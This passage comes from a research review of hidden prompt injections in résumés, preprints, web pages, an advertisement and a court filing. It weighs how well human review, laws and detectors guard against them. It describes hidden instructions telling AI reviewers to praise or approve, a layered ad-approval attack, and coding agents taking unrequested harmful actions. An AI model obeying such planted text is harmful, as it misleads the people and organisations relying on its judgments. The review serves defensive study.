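Zhang and colleagues report the largest count of hidden text in documents that people submit for a decision. They examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019. hireEZ removed names, addresses and contact details before the analysis.

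The detector first uses a program to flag text that is smaller than about 4 points, nearly matches its background, or leaves almost no ink when drawn. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged excerpts and decides whether someone hid them to manipulate screening or whether they are accidental, such as fragments of a watermark. A résumé counts as manipulated if GPT-5 classifies at least one excerpt as deliberate manipulation. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%.

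To find out how many of these were genuine, the team built a second detector that compares images of the pages with the extracted text. They ran both detectors on the same 62,029 résumés from the matching system and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
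| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The first two rows give an estimate of the main detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. All 517 résumés in the first row and 60% of the 276 in the second are probably genuine cases, or about 683 of 793 (86.1%). If the same rate holds for the whole collection, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contain deliberate manipulation, which is 0.89% of all résumés in the collection. The false-alarm rate may differ for older résumés, since the team checked only recent ones.

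Zhang and colleagues' 1% figure includes false alarms, so it may not be the conservative lower bound they call it. They reason that the detector may have missed some cases, but in the hand-checked set the false alarms outnumber the known misses. The main detector flagged 793 résumés in that set, while the confirmed and estimated genuine cases from both detectors total only 724. The 793 would be a lower bound only if both detectors had missed at least 69 other genuine cases.

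Some manipulated résumés may well have gone unflagged. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found none, but that result is statistically compatible with manipulation in up to about 3% of all unflagged résumés, or 1,800. The true share of manipulated résumés could therefore be anywhere from slightly below 1% to about 4%.

Data injections, which add content to a résumé without giving an instruction, made up 90.5% of the flagged cases in the matching system and 95.7% of those in the tracking systems. Only about 140 résumés contained a command, or roughly one in 1,400 of all the résumés. Hidden lists of skills were the most common data injection, but applicants also copied requirements from job advertisements and added certificates or work experience.

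Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden data may work better than hidden instructions. Screening software often sorts skills, experience and education into separate fields before the résumé is evaluated. A hidden skill fits one of these fields, just as the supplier's false renewal fitted the certificate field in the purchasing example, but an instruction such as "Hire Me" does not.

Many of these applicants were probably not thinking of language models. From 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of the résumés in the tracking systems already contained hidden text, which would mostly have influenced keyword searches at the time. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. The paper's abstract says that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, which fits the rise in 2024 but omits the later fall.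 In the matching system, the estimated number of manipulated résumés per month still grew, because applications increased faster than the rate fell. Commands also made up a larger share of the cases in that system (9.5%) than in the older collection (4.3%).

The study found hidden text in documents that recruitment systems had stored, but it does not show that a language model read the text or ranked anyone higher because of it. The data do not record who got an interview, and the team chose not to test the injections on live hiring systems, to avoid harming applicants. Some applicants may also really have the skills they list in hidden text. They are still gaming the search, but interviewing them as a result isn't necessarily a wrong decision. The 1% figure in the earlier formula for expected wrong decisions is therefore a fair estimate of how often people try, but it doesn't measure how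 often they succeed.

hireEZ did more than supply the résumés. It is among the affiliations listed on the paper, and it has built both detectors into its own products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The team released the detectors' code, but privacy rules and contracts prevent it from releasing the résumés. Other researchers can test the method on different documents but can't recount these.

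### Eighteen preprints and the claim that they were traps

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in preprints. Lin searched for phrases from these instructions and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with four outstanding strengths to praise and a list of very minor weaknesses to mention.

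All 18 were on the same preprint server, which computer scientists use heavily. Searches of four other servers and of published papers found none. Lin treats the count as a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is, because his search could find only phrases he already knew, in papers whose authors had not removed them. An author who hides a command in a conference submission and deletes it before posting the paper would leave no public trace.

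One author planned to withdraw their paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who used AI, which some publishers and conferences forbid. Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as asking for a review of a different paper. All the texts he found would have helped their authors.

The defence is also weak because whoever sets a trap must be able to tell when it has caught someone, and a favourable review could simply come from a human who liked the paper. The three dictated outlines come closer to working as traps, because an author might recognise the same four strengths in a review. But they also included an instruction for the model to advocate strongly for acceptance, which a trap does not need.

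The wording of the hidden instructions was nearly identical across papers, which suggests that some authors copied it from one another without much thought. Lin does not conclude that every author set out to cheat. He classifies hiding such instructions as a questionable research practice, a category for misconduct less serious than fabricating data or plagiarizing.

Some reviewers use language models, so a model may have processed some of these papers. Lin cites an estimate that AI substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. But nobody has shown that a model reviewed any of the 18 papers, or that the hidden text helped any of them get accepted. In Lin's test, the hidden commands had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for criticism.

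### A conference that hid text in every submission

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap of the kind Lin describes. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. To catch reviewers who broke the stricter rule, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review.

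The organisers picked the two phrases for each paper at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen. If both phrases appeared in a review, a model had almost certainly helped to write it. People then checked every flagged review, partly to rule out reviewers who had only mentioned the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews at 0.0001.

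The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the rule, written by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 51 had used a model for more than half of their reviews. The 795 are about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use models, so the share among reviewers who had promised not to must be higher. The organisers removed the offending reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person reviewing in return for the submission had broken the rule. This applied to 398 of the reviewers. The other 108 had no active submission of this kind, a detail the organisers corrected a week after their first announcement.

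The true number of violations is probably higher. The method was public for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by removing the hidden instruction or rewriting the model's text. Models also sometimes failed to follow the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time when the organisers tested them shortly before the submission deadline.

This is the best evidence that hidden text in a PDF reaches models in ordinary use and changes what they write. The reviewers were writing real reviews, and they submitted the models' output as their own work. A dishonest author's command would have reached the same models in the same way. But the organisers asked for two harmless phrases, and a model that inserts a phrase may still not follow an instruction to raise a score. The results contain no evidence that the hidden text changed any reviewer's opinion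 of a paper.

The hidden text led to the removal of 497 papers from the review process, but only after people had examined the model's output as evidence of a broken promise.

The Transmitter (2026) reports objections to another conference's similar use of hidden prompts. One researcher, Atito, calls the prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers expressed overwhelming support for it.

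### Commands on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They confirmed commands to AI systems on 9,676 of those pages, or about eight in a million, across 285 sites. Their larger total of 15,387 injections can't be used to calculate a rate because it includes about 3,300 that they found by searching two internet-scanning services for known phrases.

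Commands appeared in résumés nearly ninety times as often as on these web pages. The ratio is only rough because the two teams used different detection methods. A higher rate in résumés makes sense, though, because applicants know that a person or a program will judge what they submit, while most website owners don't expect that kind of evaluation.

Most of the 15,387 injections (8,894) were meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them output random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 to make bots reveal themselves. Only 502 were meant to secure a positive review and 48 to promote a job candidate, so at most 4% resembled an attack on an evaluator. Some injections had more than one purpose.

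54 templates accounted for 95% of the commands. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained a command at that time. The search relied on 3,963 known phrases, so it would have missed commands in other languages or unfamiliar wording, and it could not detect a false fact with no command attached. If website owners prefer data injection as strongly as job applicants do, the search missed most of what they hide.

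To test whether the commands work, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise the pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the hidden command in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for the page's HTML code, which can show that a passage is hidden. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still obeyed it.

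The apparent advantage of the raw formats partly reflects the failure of many models to produce any usable summary from the full HTML because the input was too long. The task was always to summarise a page, so the results don't show how often a model would change a score or an approval.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify each passage by purpose, and then checked the results by hand. Most early matches were false alarms from articles about prompt injection. The real commands included pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious commands increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

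Google did not publish the number of malicious pages in either month, so the 32% increase could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The scan also left out most social media. The researchers describe the attacks as unsophisticated and saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. They expect the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

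### An advertisement addressed to an automated reviewer

The web page most similar to the purchasing example is an advertisement for "military glasses". *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the page as a scam with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained hidden instructions to approve the advertisement, apparently intended for an AI system that checks advertisements before publication.

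One version of the page contained 24 separate attempts. Some used invisible text, and others repeated the command in several languages or encoded it so that it appeared only after the page had loaded. One was designed to close the data record that the reviewing system might be using and add a new entry marking the advertisement as approved. Another passage claimed that a compliance team had already validated the content, which is a data injection like the supplier's invented renewal.

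The author had labelled the attempts in the code as numbered layers. This suggests the author was working through a list of known techniques without knowing which would succeed, or even what kind of system would read the page.

Unit 42 presents the page as the first reported real-world attempt to get past an AI advertising review. It calls the case a "bypass" in the section heading but acknowledges in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed advertising checker. The researchers also rate each attack's severity by what the attacker wanted, because they can rarely see whether the attack worked. They therefore rate an order to delete a database as critical even if no agent ever carried it out.

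### A court filing that no model read

According to the law firm Ifrah Law, a man representing himself in the Connecticut civil case Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group filed a motion on 24 July 2026 with hidden text in tiny white type. The text, which the law firm Alston & Bird quotes from the court's order of 6 August, contained instructions for any AI model reviewing the document to produce output that agreed with the filing and to work towards granting a motion that the court had already denied.

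404 Media downloaded the plaintiff's filings from the court's website and found the hidden text. Later filings contained more hidden messages, including a link to a cartoon clip and a taunt to whoever found it. Someone at the court had noticed the scheme. Judge Walter Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the text had no system to influence. According to the law firm Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the court still revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically as punishment for the attempt.

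The case is well documented, but it proves only that someone tried. The plaintiff had guessed wrongly about how the court works.

### Whether any verdict changed

None of these cases is a confirmed example of an outsider's hidden text changing a high-stakes decision. The table lists what the evidence establishes in each case.

| Case | Hidden text found | Deployed model read it | Decision changed |
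|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, about 1% of résumés | Not shown | Not measured |
| Preprints (Lin) | Yes, 18 papers | Not shown | Not shown |
| ICML 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | Yes, placed by the organisers | Yes, for at least 795 reviews | 497 papers rejected by people, as the organisers intended |
| Web pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | Yes, 9,676 pages in the archive | Only in a laboratory test | Not measured |
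| Payment scam and fake site (Zscaler) | Yes, two campaigns | Only in a laboratory test | No agent's payment traced |
| Advertisement (Unit 42) | Yes | Not shown | No known success |
| Court filing (404 Media) | Yes | No, the court used no AI | No |

The gap is weak evidence that such changes don't happen. A successful attack leaves an ordinary approval and log, as in the purchasing example, and the person who benefits has no reason to report it. The court filing was noticed because people read it, but the researchers who studied large numbers of documents had no access to the decisions.

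A company could close much of this gap by running résumés flagged by a detector through a copy of its screening system, with and without the hidden text. This would not affect any applicant. Zhang and colleagues had the flagged résumés but left testing the hidden text's effectiveness to future work.

### How much deployed systems decide alone

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence introduced AI reviews with its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. Every submission gets one, so these reviews are the most certain way for hidden text to reach a model. Lin describes each review as a detailed synopsis, a check of the literature and a technical critique. Senior committee members and area chairs see it first, and authors and reviewers see it later.

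A hidden command cannot push a paper over a numerical threshold if the AI review has no score. It could still change the listed strengths and weaknesses, as Keuper's notes did, and an area chair would read those. But the people who make the final decision also have the human reviews.

ICML gives models a smaller official role, allowing some reviewers to use them as aids. Zhang and colleagues mention that Greenhouse and Lever filter candidates early in recruitment, but not whether anyone looks at the candidates they remove. The advertisement's author evidently expected a system that could approve content by itself, though Unit 42 does not identify such a system.

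The best-documented deployments leave the final decision to a person, and none is known to use several agents that pass findings to one another and then act without review. This may partly reflect who publishes their procedures. Conferences have to explain their rules to thousands of authors, and courts give reasons for their orders. Employers and purchasing departments have no similar duty to describe how their software rejected someone, so the systems with the least human checking may also be the hardest to find in the public record.

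## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Most employers that use AI in hiring say that a person takes part. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Whether a reviewer could stop a manipulated document depends on what share of cases they see, whether they see them before the decision takes effect, and whether they have the original document or only a score.

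### Four ways to involve a person

A company can have someone approve every decision, review a random sample, review only borderline cases, or hear appeals. Sampling and borderline review count as human validation only for the cases they select, and only if the system holds them until the reviewer finishes. Appeals come after the decision has taken effect. The table applies each arrangement to the supplier whose hidden line made an expired certificate pass as valid.

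| Arrangement | Would the officer see this application? | Could it stop the false approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Yes | Yes, if the officer compares page 6 with the record |
| Random sample of 5% of approvals | With a 5% chance | Rarely |
| Review of scores from 65 to 75 | No, the score is 81 | No |
| Appeal | No, an approved supplier has no reason to appeal | No |

Human review of borderline scores fails here because the attack moves the score out of the borderline range. The clean PDF scored 74, so an officer would have reviewed it. With the hidden line, it scored 81 and skipped review. An attacker who asks for the highest possible score also avoids review, without knowing that officers check borderline files.

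Random sampling seldom stops a particular false approval, but it can reveal a trick that many suppliers use. Suppose 40 of the company's 2,000 approvals are false and an officer examines 5% of all approvals. The chance that the sample includes at least one false approval is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the officer recognises only half of the false approvals in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 64%. If the suppliers all copied the same line, one discovery may be enough to find the rest, because the company can search its stored files for that line. The other approvals may have taken effect by then.

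Appeals work best against attacks that cause rejections. Safin and colleagues' validator blocked many legitimate tasks after it read a forged approval. A supplier who lost a contract that way would have reason to complain, and the complaint could lead someone to open the file.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The sentence that led to the approval appears only in the extracted text, so an officer who read both the page and the agents' summary would not see it.

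An officer with the PDF could still reach the right decision, because page 6 contradicts the record. But the officer might blame a scanning error, correct the field and never check whether other suppliers had used the same trick. A hidden list of skills in a résumé is harder to catch because nothing on the visible page contradicts it, so the recruiter would have to notice that the skills don't appear there.

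A useful review screen would show the extracted text beside an image of the page and highlight any words that appear in only one of them. Each field in the record would link to the passage it came from, so that "valid, renewed in April" leads to the hidden line rather than just to a 40-page file. The screen would also show the verdict the system reaches without the suspect passage, which in the example is a score of 74 and a failed compliance check.

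Because scores vary between runs, the system should judge each version several times. Even a large difference between versions proves only that the passage affected the verdict. A true statement about a renewal would do the same, so the officer would still have to check the claim with the issuing body.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval screens for coding agents and found that the most common prompts show the least information, often just a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that failures in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

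An approval also covers only what the reviewer is asked to confirm, as *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out. An officer who confirms a score on the purchasing screen has not confirmed anything about the certificate.

Adding the agent's explanation may not help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found explanations can make people rely too much on a machine's advice, but reduce that overreliance when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone. The reader agent would probably explain that the issuing body had confirmed the renewal in April, which would make the supplier's claim more convincing. A link to the hidden line would make the claim easy to check.

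### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. A false approval in the purchasing system can lead to both errors, because the record is wrong and nothing warns the officer about it.

Wilson and colleagues tested how skewed AI recommendations affect people's hiring decisions. Their 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two belonged to one other racial group. The fifth candidate's résumé was written for a different job. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them control how strongly the recommendations favoured either group.

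Across 1,526 decisions, participants who saw no recommendations or balanced ones chose both groups at about the same rate. When the recommendations were moderately skewed, participants followed them closely, with no statistically significant difference between the recommendations and their choices. When the recommendations for high-status jobs favoured only one group, about 90% of decisions favoured that group too. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they called them poor or unimportant, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

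The study probably overstates how readily people would accept an expired certificate. The four qualified candidates had résumés of similar quality, so participants who followed the advice were not ignoring evidence that one candidate was better. The experiment mainly measures how much a recommendation influences a choice between similar candidates.

In the study by Wilson and colleagues, participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 trials (15%), although the AI never recommended that candidate. The researchers excluded those trials as failures of attention. At about a minute per résumé, people evidently miss plain facts even without misleading AI advice.

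Recruiters do correct some errors in AI recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the gender balance of AI recommendations with that of the shortlists recruiters made from them, using a measure where higher scores are fairer. The recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the shortlists scored 0.791. Shortlists by recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813, so oversight removed most of the gap between the AI recommendations and manual search.

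Medical studies can measure reviewers' errors because the right answer is known. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

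In the earlier worked example, injections made 40 of 10,000 verdicts wrong, or one in 250. A purchasing officer would therefore see manipulated records far less often than these radiologists saw bad suggestions, and would have much longer to learn to trust the system. That might well make the officer less watchful, though the mammogram study did not vary the error rate.

Pathologists resisted wrong AI advice better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment 38 times, or about 7%, and right advice led them to correct a mistake 29 times. The 7% somewhat understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

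The pathologists' resistance may be partly due to recording their judgments first, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The two medical studies differed too much in tasks and participants to isolate the effect of this step. A purchasing officer could likewise note the certificate's expiry date before opening the agents' record.

Some reviewers are more likely than others to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the predicted chance of doing so on an easy identification task was 8.3% for West Point cadets and 18.2% for the general public. But wrong advice can also mislead reviewers trained in AI. In a trial that Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, AI-trained physicians who received some erroneous suggestions from ChatGPT had a mean diagnostic accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct ones.

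A company can change how much work checking takes more easily than it can change its staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people could correct an AI system's suggestions, and they corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. An officer who has to find page 6 in a long PDF is therefore likely to catch fewer errors than one whose screen opens on that page.

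### Approving the same kind of request all day

Coding agents ask for permission before they run commands, and frequent users may see hundreds of requests in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and the company's later figure, from August 2026, is 97%.

Most of the commands that agents submit for approval are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Testing whether reviewers still read the commands requires including one they should refuse.

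Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of human review with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

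Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed. A reviewer placed behind this classifier would have stopped about 5% of the remaining dangerous commands, well below the 13.6% that the testers caught overall. For a company that already has a good automatic check, 5% is the better estimate of h, the share of remaining errors a person catches.

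Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default in its own product, so it had an interest in how the comparison turned out. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, and people might take more care with their own code. Still, the testers could plainly see the dangerous command, while an officer who sees only "81, pass" has less information to judge by.

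People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Many of those plans are probably rejected for their approach rather than for safety, but users must have formed an opinion of a plan to reject it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users switch on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. For the purchasing company, this favours one review of the finished case, with the evidence attached, over approval after each agent's step.

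An attacker can also deliberately tire reviewers by flooding them with approval requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated this attack and found that it always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited, and 45 to 60% of the time in most designs with limits. The simulated approvers were programs, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against people.

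None of these studies gave reviewers a document with injected text. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's proposed actions, using four screens that showed different evidence. They judged actions, not applications or papers. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examined how injected content from a service provider affects a user's choices, but it used simulated users. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for injections in what an agent sees on a screen, assumes that nobody is watching, though it acknowledges that real users might notice the malicious message and step in.

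The value of h for injected documents is therefore unknown. The human studies make a value near 1 implausible for a busy reviewer who sees only a recommendation. They provide much less evidence about a reviewer whose screen highlights a sentence that is not on the page, because no one in the studies had that help.

### What checking costs

Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute per qualified résumé, to match the time pressure of real screening. Physicians working without a language model took much longer in the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), averaging 565 seconds per case, or more than nine minutes. The table uses the earlier assumptions of six minutes per file, 10,000 applications and 2,000 approvals.

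| What the officer checks | Files | Time per file | Total | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 10,000 | 6 minutes | 1,000 hours | Fatigue |
| Every approval | 2,000 | 6 minutes | 200 hours | Wrongful rejections |
| Only the certificate page of each approval | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 17 hours | False claims about anything else |
| Only files whose text and page image disagree | About 100 | 6 minutes | 10 hours | False claims in visible text, and hidden text that the software misses |

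The officer would review 100 files if software flagged about 1% of applications, the rate at which Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged résumés. If those files included all 40 wrong verdicts and the officer recognised half of them, the officer would spend about half an hour for each one caught, compared with 50 hours when reviewing every application. The officer would also have few enough files to read them properly.

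Checking the certificate page is a useful second measure because it does not depend on the detector. It protects the field that can turn a rejection into an approval, however the supplier corrupted it. It would not catch a forged certificate printed on page 6, because the officer would need the issuing body's register to detect the forgery.

Some decisions also put more at risk than others. If a tenth of the approved suppliers receive 80% of the company's spending, a full 20-hour review of those 200 covers most of the money. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly proposes stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. But in the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, which assumed that each request made the next approval more likely, reducing the number of requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

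### The case for full automation

A thousand hours of checking is about six months of full-time work. Honest suppliers would wait longer for an answer, and some would probably go elsewhere. An automated system applies the same threshold to the last file of the day as to the first. The block rate of Anthropic's classifier stayed flat regardless of session length.

Human reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If the purchasing officer reversed 1% of the correct verdicts among the 10,000, that would add about 100 wrong decisions, while the officer's work on manipulated files prevented only 20. Letting the officer hold a case and ask for more evidence, but not reverse it alone, would avoid many of these mistakes, though it would cause some delay.

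Goh and colleagues' trial is some of the best evidence that a person can reduce a model's performance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median diagnostic score of 76% with a language model and 74% without one, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access evidently left much of its ability unused.

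This supports automation when no one has tampered with the input. The trial's cases contained no text planted to mislead the model, so the trial does not show which of the two would judge a manipulated file better.

Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

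Full automation is therefore easiest to defend where decisions are numerous, easily reversed and based partly on evidence that the applicant did not write. The purchasing system makes many decisions, but the supplier provides every field in its record.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. People exercise this right after the decision is made, so it resembles an appeal more than a prior check.

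In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who signs whatever the system recommends. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

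As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, both the agency that produces the score and the lender must therefore comply. According to the law firm Bristows in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

The judgment was about credit, but its reasoning could also apply to a company that sells candidate scores to employers. A recruiter who almost always follows those scores, as Wilson's participants did with severely skewed recommendations, would seem to draw strongly on them. The recruiter's final click would then not exempt the score from Article 22. Courts would still have to decide how much independent judgment is enough to exempt it.

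Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, and they must remain aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It also does not mention hidden text, though a reviewer who cannot see what the model read will struggle to interpret its output correctly.

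These duties do not apply yet because a July 2026 amendment postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The duties for systems in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as employment, education and credit assessment, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

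California's governor signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, though the law does not define "primarily". If that person cannot corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

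A human reviewer may check the decision against the data the system used or against other sources, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The choice matters if someone has tampered with the data. A reviewer who compares a false finding with the false record it was based on will find that they agree. An interview or an independent file could expose the error.

The California law does not cover hiring. A broader version, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotions and most other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

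None of the three laws would require the purchasing company to keep its officer. Article 22 protects individuals, so it would not normally cover a supplier that is a company. Annex III does not list ordinary purchasing, and California's rules protect employees.

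## Tests of technical defences

If the purchasing company lets its system approve suppliers without an officer's review, it has to rely on technical defences. It can add one where software extracts the text from the PDF, where a model reads that text, where agents pass on their results, or where the orchestrator acts on those results. Researchers have tested defences at each of these points, but they usually checked whether an agent followed a harmful instruction, not whether a score stayed correct.

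### Comparing the page with its text

The earliest check compares the extracted text with the words recognised in an image of each page, as Zhang and colleagues' second résumé detector does. Judging by their hand-checked samples, about 93% of the detector's flags were correct, and it found about 77% of the known manipulated résumés. These figures don't measure how well it would work against applicants who were trying to evade it.

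A company could also give the model only the page images, so that hidden text never reaches it. Comparing the page with its text catches hidden text that a human reader would miss, but with either method the supplier can still print the false line in ordinary type. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) reports a test of a model that processes applications for municipal aid, in which attacks in visible free text succeeded in 12.5% of trials, compared with 4.7% for hidden text and metadata.

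### Detectors and warnings

A detector is a program or model that classifies text as an injection or ordinary content. Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when injections are rare. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of nine small open models to recognise when an injection had taken control of an agent. For Qwen3-14B, the classifier caught 97% of hijacked runs and raised false alarms on 5% of normal ones.

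Suppose a detector did equally well on the 10,000 applications in the earlier example, 100 of which contain an injection. It would flag 97 of those and 495 of the others, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Real results would probably be worse, because Zhu and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the same four kinds of attack.

In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, a small ready-made detector, on academic papers. The detector can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they split each paper into pieces and gave the lowest possible score to any paper with a flagged piece. Under attack, the system accepted only 10.6% of the papers that deserved rejection, but it also rejected 88.1% of those that deserved acceptance.

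The papers behind the 88.1% figure contained injected text, so the detector may have been right to flag them. The figure therefore doesn't establish Xin and colleagues' conclusion that the detector cannot tell injections from legitimate writing. Measuring false alarms requires papers without injections. Much of the damage came from rejecting every flagged paper. A conference could instead remove the flagged passage or send the paper to a person.

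Developers can also try simpler measures, such as warning the model about injections, repeating the user's task after the outside text, or filtering out suspicious keywords. Zhu and colleagues tested six such measures in simulated banking tasks, where an attack succeeded if the agent called the tool the attacker had chosen. All six made the two Qwen models tested slightly easier to hijack. For Qwen3-14B, the attack success rate rose from 82% to between 83% and 89%, depending on the measure.

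These results may not apply to stronger models. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, a simple warning stopped most of the forgeries that would otherwise have succeeded. The other Qwen model was also a poor test case, since attacks already succeeded 97% of the time without a defence.

### Orders blocked, false facts missed

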